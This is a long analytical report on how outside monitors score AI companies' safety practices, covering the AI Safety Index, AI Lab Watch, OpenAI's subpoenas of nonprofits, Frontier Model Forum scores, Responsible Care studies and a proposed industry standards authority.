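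| Company | Score and grade | If the company had | New score and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66, C+ | endorsed the statement | 2.73, B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | endorsed the statement | 2.35, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01, C | ignored the survey | 1.94, C- |
| Meta | 1.32, D+ | ignored the survey | 1.25, D |
| xAI | 0.65, F | answered the survey | 0.72, D- |

Only Meta's grade improved in July 2026, and it might not have improved without the company's survey reply. The ranking is much more stable, as only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01, would swap places if the Institute dropped the survey indicator. The real effects could be smaller or larger because each reviewer decides how much weight to give an indicator.

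The survey is worth including because a company that answers an outsider's questions is more open than one that doesn't. The replies also inform other grades. For example, Meta and Google DeepMind supplied details of internal reporting arrangements that the reviewers would otherwise have lacked.

The case for including the statement is weaker. Endorsing a ban gives no information about a company's products or practices, and a careful company might reject the ban because it thinks other rules would work better. A company's view on a ban is still some evidence of how seriously it takes the risk, particularly if its leaders warn of catastrophe. The Institute could report who has endorsed the statement without counting it towards a grade.

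Grading positions on legislation raises a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Google DeepMind opposed classing general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act and argued for regulating the uses of AI instead. A reviewer who wants strict rules for developers would mark the company down for this, but one who agrees with the company might not, even though the entry is accurate.

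The choice of domains affects the scores more than any single indicator does. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the total, although the Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Without that domain, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9 and OpenAI's to between 2.4 and 2.5, and the top four would keep their order. The Institute's decision to include it therefore lowers scores across the industry but doesn't explain why Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

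### Why two monitors rank the leaders differently

Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI just ahead of Anthropic in their study of the White House commitments. The Index puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and both rankings have Google third.

The White House study and the Index rank OpenAI and Anthropic differently, but neither ranking shows that the other is wrong. OpenAI led the White House study by one indicator out of 30, so a single different judgement could have produced a tie. The Index also covers matters the 2023 pledge left out. In the Index, the companies differ most on governance and accountability, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. That domain accounts for more than 0.15 of Anthropic's 0.38 lead. The White House study's evidence ends in December 2024, and the Index's ends in June 2026.

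Scores for model-weight security differ much more. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI 67%, while none of the seven companies scored above 5% on AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by Zach Stein-Perlman. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had published evidence of basic measures, such as limits on staff access. Stein-Perlman asked whether they were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. A company could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so quoting either percentage without its criterion could mislead readers.

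Stein-Perlman called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When the site launched, one reader objected that it seemed to penalise companies for releasing their models openly, which the reader did not think was clearly harmful. Changing the weights would not settle that disagreement, which is about what counts as safe behaviour.

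Agreement between monitors can also be weak evidence when they share sources. The Index takes some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, so if SaferAI missed a document, the Index's reviewers might miss it too, and the matching results would look like independent confirmation. The Institute reduces this risk by leaving the scoring to its own panel.

Small teams also make simple mistakes. The Index introduces its list of nine companies as "eight", and it gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. DeepSeek scored much lower than the other two, so the repetition suggests that companies that publish little get less individual attention, though all three may well need the same advice. Public Citizen's conflicting figures for data-centre lobbying are a similarly minor error and easy to correct.

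### Writing for the scorecard

A public scorecard gives companies a list of things to publish. The Index carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes grades easier to compare but gives companies time to learn what earns credit. Reviewers gave a little credit to companies that had no safety framework but had signed relevant commitments, even though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

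A whistleblowing policy can help employees even if the company published it only to raise its grade. The danger is that a company will publish a policy instead of changing its conduct. The Index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonably good, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could notice this because the Index has a separate indicator for a company's record on whistleblowing and accepts press reports as evidence.

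### The end of AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in the spring of 2024 as an unfunded project with no institution behind it. By July it had pages on companies' commitments, integrity and policy advocacy. In May 2025 he added a new scorecard and a second website, on companies' risk assessments, and in June he argued that the companies' test reports mostly failed to support their safety claims.

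In September 2025 he posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. The second website was also last updated that month. A project that depends on one unpaid person can end without any pressure from industry, because that person is tired or finds another job.

One of his last posts, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, shows what was lost. It recorded companies' formally registered positions on SB 1047 as "Oppose Unless Amended" for Google, "Concerns" for Meta and "Support If Amended" for Anthropic. These are more precise than a column that marks Google and Meta as opposed. The post also mixed records with opinions. He called OpenAI's letter on SB 53 "wrong/deceitful" and predicted that the super PAC Leading the Future would be deceptive. Readers could follow the links and judge for themselves, but a successor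 would do better to separate records from opinions.

Nobody seems to have taken over the whole site. The Index extended the site's record of safety research to more companies, and the Institute's sheets on legislation partly overlap with the advocacy page. But the Index appears only twice a year, whereas Stein-Perlman could update a page the day a company changed its position. In July 2026 the Institute still listed AI Lab Watch's latest update as 15 September 2025, so the site did not cover Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause.

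### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for The Midas Project. That month a sheriff's deputy also served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, during dinner. By October at least seven nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, had disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them.

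OpenAI demanded the names of all of The Midas Project's funders, the dates and amounts of their gifts, and every document and communication about OpenAI's governance, its structure and any change to that structure. The Midas Project had helped publish The OpenAI Files, a report on the company that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have exposed the report's sources. From Encode, OpenAI demanded all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's potential effect on the company.

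OpenAI linked the demands to Musk's lawsuit against its conversion to a for-profit structure. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had backed Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial rival. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

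Kwon also wrote that The Midas Project had formed "suddenly" around the time Musk sued. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. That puts its founding around March 2024, close to Musk's first lawsuit at the end of February. The timing is not evidence that Musk paid the group, and Johnston said he would have answered a simple question about Musk.

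Asking who funds a critic is legitimate, and monitors constantly ask this about industry groups. OpenAI had some basis for asking the Future of Life Institute, since Musk had donated to it in the past. But OpenAI's demands went far beyond funding to include Encode's private messages about a state safety bill. A donor's name could show a link to Musk, whereas those messages would mainly show how Encode had lobbied against OpenAI's position. *OpenAI #15*, a sharply critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who isn't a lawyer, similarly distinguishes sending a subpoena, which is routine, from asking for this much because a group had filed a brief.

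Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while SB 53 was under debate. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. In a letter to the governor's office, the company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements, in which case the request went well beyond harmonisation.

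Even some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". In August, a judge in the Musk case had already said that, after seeing how broad some of OpenAI's requests for evidence were, the court was reconsidering its decision to allow them.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk did not fund it, and had heard nothing more by 10 October. Johnston had also not produced everything OpenAI wanted. No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the two groups had to comply. OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial.

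The subpoenas burdened their recipients even without a ruling. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached for legal cover had turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Whatever OpenAI intended, a one-person monitor that can't buy insurance has a strong reason to hesitate before publishing its next report.

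### Making a monitor checkable

Monitors can protect themselves and their readers by publishing enough for others to check their work. The table compares four monitors on three basic practices.

| Monitor | Published evidence | Dated versions | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Grading sheets and survey replies, but not individual grades | Two editions a year, with a cut-off date for evidence | A survey before grading, but no described step for disputing a grade |
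| Wang and colleagues | A reason for every score | One edition, with a cut-off date | None in the published method |
| Brennan Center | Companies' letters and emails | Three rounds of replies | Questions to companies before publication |
| AI Lab Watch | Scores with explanations | Updates until September 2025 | Open comments on posts |

Of the four, the Brennan Center gave companies the best right of reply, though it accepted their answers without checking them. Wang and colleagues did the most to let others recalculate their results. A monitor could combine the two by sending each company its draft scores, allowing two weeks for objections, and publishing the objections beside the final scores. It should correct factual mistakes but change its judgements only if the company supplies new evidence.

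Monitors need to keep a public log of corrections that shows the old entry, the new one and the date. The Index invites suggestions by email, which is useful, but a reader who finds two different grades for OpenAI in the same document needs to know which one the Institute considers correct.

Funding is harder to disclose because some donors want privacy. A reasonable minimum is to name every donor who supplies more than a small share of the budget, and any donor with a financial interest in a company under review. Publishing donors' names in advance would give a company less reason to demand them in court. Monitors should not have to reveal confidential sources.

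The Future of Life Institute could disclose its reviewers' ties to AI companies by having them answer questions it already asks about outside testers. Its 2026 survey asks companies whether each tester has financial ties to them, a role in their governance or a commercial dependence on them. The Institute could add a question about legal disputes and publish the reviewers' answers. Revanur's entry would then include Encode's brief and OpenAI's subpoena, and readers could decide how much either mattered.

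## What monitoring can show about whether self-regulation works

Even a monitor that has no conflicts of interest and makes no calculation errors needs the right records for its question. People who ask whether self-regulation works may be asking any of four questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Records that bear on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did members keep their promises? | The pledge, companies' documents, outside tests, leaks, replies to monitors | Silence can hide either compliance or a breach |
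| Did membership change their conduct? | The same measurements before and after joining, for members and similar outsiders | Members may have been different already |
| Did the promises reduce harm? | Reports of incidents, thefts and misuse | Many incidents never become public |
| Did the coalition delay or weaken a law? | Drafts of bills, lobbying filings, letters to officials, officials' reasons for waiting | Nobody can observe the law that would have passed otherwise |

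Self-regulation can succeed by some measures and not others. A company that promises to test its models for dangerous behaviour can keep that promise without changing anything if it already runs such tests. It could also hire more testers and still release a model that causes harm. A coalition might prevent some harm while delaying a law that would have prevented more.

Scores like those for the 2023 White House pledge mainly help show whether companies kept their promises, but they measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Wang and colleagues recommended regular company reports partly to find out whether companies had done anything differently because of the pledge.

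### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

One of their results looks like evidence that membership changes conduct. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores on the White House pledge. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, each had 20 points out of 30, four more than IBM, the highest-scoring non-member. Luck is a poor explanation, because six companies picked at random from the 16 would be the top six only once in 8,008 picks.

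Part of the gap comes from the rubric, since Forum membership can earn points directly. Of the 30 indicators, one gives a point for sharing information with other companies, one for belonging to a forum that develops shared standards, and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Membership alone could therefore earn three points, or 10% of the total, but at most two of them can separate Forum members from the rest, because all 16 companies got the standards point by joining a consortium run by the US government.

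All six members got both points, and the published reasons for Amazon and Anthropic cite the Forum for both. Of the other ten companies, three got the point for sharing information with companies and one got the point for a forum that shares information on risks. The table shows two ways of correcting for this overlap.

| Scoring rule | Six members | Other ten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 74.4% | 40.7% | 33.8 points |
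| Both indicators removed for everyone | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30.5 points |
| Two points taken from members only | 67.8% | 40.7% | 27.1 points |

The scoring in the last row is deliberately harsh on the members, but Amazon and Meta still get 18 points, ahead of IBM's 16. The overlap somewhat inflates the gap but does not account for all of it.

Early signing is harder to separate from membership. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. But six of the seven early signatories were Forum members by the end of 2024, so the early signatories and the members are almost the same companies. The exception, Inflection AI, scored 37%, but this is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early. Microsoft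 hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and a company in that position would probably have published little whether or not it belonged to the Forum.

Size does not explain the ranking well. Apple, one of the largest companies, came last, and Nvidia scored 50%. Anthropic had far fewer employees than IBM but scored eight points higher.

Selection effects probably matter most. These are differences between members and non-members that existed before the members joined, so membership did not cause them. The Forum looks for companies that can develop or deploy frontier models and have published guidelines for evaluating them, and the rubric gives points for much the same things. All six members got the points for testing their own models and for including AI in their rewards for people outside the company who report flaws. Only one of the ten non-members got each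 of those points. Five members and no non-members got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

The Forum may still have helped. Wang and colleagues point out that it has published technical reports partly to make voluntary commitments easier to keep. Its four founders also averaged 78%, compared with 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. Longer membership might have raised the founders' scores, but companies that care enough about safety disclosure to found a forum would probably have scored well anyway. The ranking could also have arisen if the Forum only admitted companies that already tested their models and had no effect on them afterward.

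### A comparison before and after joining

Amazon and Meta offer the best chance of separating the Forum's effect from selection. The four founders set up the Forum in the month they signed the White House pledge, so nobody can tell which changed their behaviour. Amazon and Meta signed the pledge when the founders did but joined the Forum ten months later.

A monitor could use archived documents to score both companies on the same indicators at the end of 2023, in April 2024, at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025. It would have to drop the two indicators that reward Forum membership. The scorers should not know the date of each document or, as far as possible, which company wrote it, because someone who expects membership to help might read the later documents more generously.

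The monitor also needs to compare members with companies that did not join the Forum, since disclosure may have been rising across the industry. Amazon and Meta signed the Seoul commitments in the month they joined the Forum, so a later change in their disclosure could result from either. Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI are useful comparisons because they signed both the White House pledge and the Seoul commitments but stayed outside the Forum.

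Suppose Amazon and Meta gained an average of six points between April and December 2024, and the comparison companies gained four. The estimated effect of joining would be the difference, two points. If Amazon and Meta had already been gaining faster than the others before April, those two points might reflect that earlier trend.

With two companies joining and three for comparison, one unusual firm could still change the result. The Forum's reports are also public, so if Cohere or IBM used them, the comparison would understate the Forum's effect because nonmembers would have benefited too. The scores would still measure disclosure, so to study conduct, the monitor would need records such as how long outside testers had with each model before its release.

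Amazon's and Meta's current membership is unconfirmed. If they have left, monitors can also test whether the companies continued practices that began after May 2024 after leaving.

### Why weak performers join

Coalitions don't always attract the best performers, because in some industries the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from joining. A monitor comparing members with non-members therefore can't assume that selection biases the results in members' favor.

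Companies in the same industry share a reputation. If one causes a disaster, the public may blame, and legislators may regulate, all of them. Each company would therefore like the others to spend money on preventing disasters. Free riding means benefiting from that spending without paying a share of it. A company can free ride without joining the trade association because, as Nash observes in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, lobbying that helps the whole industry also helps firms that never joined. A member can also free ride by signing the code and not doing the work it requires.

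*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses free riding and two related problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts weak performers who want its good name. Moral hazard occurs when members do less than they promised because nobody can see what they do.

A weak performer can gain a lot from membership. It can learn basic methods that better firms already use. After an accident, it can tell a court or a journalist that it followed accepted practice. If every member displays the same logo, outsiders also find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones.

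Something similar could happen in AI, even though the Forum's members scored well. They build the most capable models, so a loss of public trust would probably hurt them more than it would hurt most companies. Their scores reflect how much they publish about safety rather than how much risk they create.

### What happened under Responsible Care

The best-studied example of these problems is Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association started in 1989. The association's members wanted to repair a reputation badly damaged by accidents, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In industry polls, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

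The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should do but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for failing to meet the requirements.

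King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this reduced pollution. They could do so because the US government had required factories to report toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of business, and treated a factory that emitted more than predicted as a poor performer.

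Poor performers, large firms, well-known firms and firms in dirtier parts of the industry were more likely to be in Responsible Care. Once the programme began, members reduced their emissions relative to similar factories more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care helped and no strong evidence that it did harm.

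The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who had followed only the programme's members could have mistaken this industry-wide decline for an effect of the programme.

In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for firms' reasons for joining. They used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, which would also enrol the owner's Louisiana plant. The New Jersey pressure gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads easily between a firm's plants, and the researchers ran statistical checks for that.

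In this draft, the programme's members did no better than non-members once the researchers adjusted for differences between plants and for firms' reasons for joining. Before those adjustments, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year from 1990 to 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised this measure of pollution by 7–9%, which would cancel more than a year of the average decline. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), uses a larger database of 3,278 plants, so the draft's percentages are not the final estimates.

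The results for accidents look better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) accounted for firms choosing whether to join by using regulatory pressure over pollution, which affects that choice but should not directly affect a firm's accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, count this among the studies that found self-regulation improved performance. Companies may have done more about accidents because an explosion damages their own plant, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. If so, AI companies might take promises to protect their model weights more seriously than promises to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people.

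From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside party. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change. They found no statistically significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. A certifier may check that a company has the required management system without measuring how well the system works. Members may also have already made the easiest improvements.

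| Study | Data | Outcome | Finding for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | No sign of faster improvement; possibly slower |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, draft | 2,735 plants, 1,523 firms, 1988–2001 | Pollution per employee | No reduction; an increase in several versions |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms, 1988–2001 | Accidents | Improvement |
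| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 566 firms, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory certification | No significant change |

Responsible Care may have protected its members from the effects of each other's accidents even where it did not reduce pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how one chemical firm's accident hurt other firms. They found that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Members could therefore have honestly told a monitor that the programme was working, even if they had not become any cleaner.

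One industry's programme can't show whether self-regulation works in every other industry. King and Lenox contrast the programme they studied with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up and which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute had few members, which faced little economic competition. It could also turn to a federal regulator, and it twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member. One of those cases ended with an order to shut down. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and no US agency has comparable power over them.

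### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted government supervision for the standards body they are planning. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that companies submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

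A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Hadas Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). 李 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the plan for a regulator, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the companies were already talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

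The working group thinks the authority should support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. The authority would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Publishing these details could help monitors a great deal. The group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, though some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

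Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. By late September, the three companies hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

The authority's model, FINRA, has powers that the reported plan lacks. The table compares it with Hassabis's proposal and the companies' later plan.

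| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary, then compulsory for US release | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once compulsory | Not set out |
| Government supervision | Securities and Exchange Commission | Based on FINRA's model | None |
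| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported |

These features depend on one another. FINRA's threat to expel a firm is serious because a brokerage generally can't deal with the public unless it is a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals against its penalties, which gives members some protection from unfair treatment by their rivals. If an AI company could leave the authority and go on releasing models, expulsion would do little more than hurt its reputation.

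Competition law could also limit what a purely private authority can do. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict how far companies can penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to be careful about jointly punishing a rival, even for good reasons. A statute could give the authority clearer power to penalise companies.

FINRA's industry funding creates a conflict of interest, which FINRA tries to manage by having more public governors than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that public governors can acquire conflicts of their own over time. It would therefore be useful for monitors to count industry and public seats, but they would also need to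 record each governor's past jobs and financial ties.

### What the authority would have to publish

Outsiders could learn very little from a statement that every member had met the authority's standards. To judge it, they would need at least:

- a dated list of members, with the companies it turned away and the reasons;
- its definition of a frontier model, and the names of the models it assessed or left out;
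- every version of its standards, with the changes that members requested;
- for each assessed model, who tested it, how long they had, what they could not access, and whether the company released it despite objections;
- the number of incidents reported under one fixed definition, including for the year before the authority opened;
- the names of certified auditors, what members pay them, and any certificates withdrawn;
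- penalties, with the companies' names;
- its donors, its directors' votes and any requests it makes to governments.

The incident figures for the earlier year are the easiest item to forget and would be hard to reconstruct later. Without them, monitors could see whether reported incidents rose or fell under the authority but could not compare them with earlier levels. An early rise in reports might also mean only that companies had begun counting properly.

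The rule about access matters because companies now decide for each release what outside testers can see, usually under confidentiality agreements. A model could pass every test that outside testers were allowed to run and still have a dangerous ability that nobody looked for.

Some findings would have to stay secret. If testers discover that a model can attack power grids, a detailed report might help someone carry out such an attack. The authority could still publish how many models failed a test, how many companies fixed the problem before release, and how long the fixes took. It could release more detail once the danger had passed.

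### The arguments for and against self-regulation

The usual argument for self-regulation is speed. Company leaders can agree on a pledge in a few weeks, whereas a legislature may take years and then find that the technology has changed. But companies can drop rules as quickly as they adopt them, and the leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Companies also take longer to agree when they are trying to settle more than the text of a pledge. Five months after Hassabis made his proposal, the authority still had no announced launch, membership rules or enforcement powers.

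The companies also have much of the expertise. Hassabis argues that a testing body needs substantial money, probably mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations piece agrees that expertise has moved into private companies, but it proposes that companies pay for shared testing tools while neutral funders pay for setting the standards for what counts as safe. That seems better than excluding the companies or letting them pay for everything, if neutral funders can be found.

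Supporters can also point to voluntary rules that became law. AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Legislators had working examples to build on, but they may copy the gaps in those examples too. California's law still leaves companies to write many of their own thresholds. A voluntary scheme is a better guide for legislators if it records what failed as well as what companies were willing to accept.

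Critics fear that self-regulation delays law. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, Graham Steele (2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. There is some direct evidence that voluntary schemes affect arguments over AI law. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree among themselves first, and OpenAI asked California to accept membership of other safety schemes as compliance with SB 53.

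It is much harder to show that a scheme changed what the government did. The federal plan stalled before the companies decided to go ahead without it, which suggests that the stall led to the proposed authority rather than the reverse. The plan's best-known opponents, Zuckerberg and Huang, run companies that were not planning the authority. The 2023 White House pledge was supposed to last until regulation arrived. Congress has still not passed a comparable law, but that could easily have happened without any pledge.

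A monitor could collect better evidence by recording each time an official, legislator or company cites a voluntary scheme as a reason to wait, drop a clause or grant an exemption. It should then check what happened to the clause. Lobbying totals don't provide this information.

Self-regulation may also keep out rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from looser rules or a role in writing them, but his complaint could still be right.

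Public regulation also imposes costs on small firms, so a barrier alone doesn't show that a private scheme is unjustified. A monitor should ask whether the rule reduces a real risk and whether a smaller or open-model developer could meet it in some other way. It could compare what members and non-members pay for the same test and how long each waits, and check whether a rejected company can appeal to someone other than its competitors. This information will matter more if customers or governments start to require the scheme's approval, because companies could then have no real choice about joining.

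The planned authority is easiest to defend as a temporary arrangement with a set date for government supervision to begin. Without that date, its supporters are asking the public to trust that companies will later accept powers they can currently avoid. The companies' earlier request for federal oversight is a reason to trust them, but a public commitment to accept it on specific terms would be a stronger one.

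### Whether monitoring changes conduct

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can find out what members are doing and make sure poor performance has consequences. They mention the press and nonprofits as candidates, along with regulators and independent certifiers. Publicity could work without fines if customers, staff or legislators act on what the monitor finds.

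Ratings seem to affect how companies behave. A study by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, summarised in The Society Pages, examined environmental ratings and pollution at thousands of public companies and found that ratings were linked to the behaviour of both the rated companies and their peers. This is encouraging for AI scorecards, but AI monitors usually have no equivalent of a pollution measurement and have to rely on what companies publish.

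Monitors can also help other people put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The researcher, who read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use for their own purposes. A scorecard might therefore affect companies through a later campaign or bill, even if no company responds to it directly.

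Responsible Care shows how difficult it can be to credit a monitor with a change. The chemical association had invited the public to "track us". In 1998 the Public Interest Research Groups, a network of US campaign groups, responded by telephoning 187 of the members' facilities in 25 states with seven basic questions. At 72 of them (39%), the callers could not reach anyone to answer. This was a good test of conduct because it did not depend on what the companies chose to publish.

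Four years later, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care said the programme had taken Lenox's research seriously, had replaced its old codes with a new management system, and had set up a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But King and Lenox had already noted in 2000 that the association was moving towards outside verification, and fears about security after the attacks of September 2001 may have had more influence than a paper on emissions. The research probably added to the pressure for change, but nobody can say how much. The later certification requirement had no clear effect on accidents, so it would have been premature for a monitor to count the new rules as a success.

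In AI, it is also unclear whether the companies that published safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline were responding to The Midas Project and other monitors or only to the deadline. Replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey are clearer evidence that monitoring changed what companies disclosed.

A monitor could measure this effect by repeating Wang and colleagues' study as an experiment. It would pick half of the new zero scores at random, write to the companies about only those, and score everything again a year later. Suppose it started with 224 zeros, the number in Wang and colleagues' final scores, and companies then published evidence for 30 of the 112 it had raised and 10 of the 112 it had not. The letters would probably have prompted about 20 of the disclosures.

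Companies that received a letter might also look at the rest of their record, which would make the letters seem less effective than they were. The monitor would have to keep the unmentioned half of the scores unpublished until the end of the year, and some campaigners would reasonably object to withholding evidence of a possible safety failure. The monitor could leave urgent failings out of the experiment and raise them immediately. To learn whether the companies had changed their conduct as well, it would need to add checks like the 1998 telephone calls. For example, it could report a harmless flaw to each company and time the reply.
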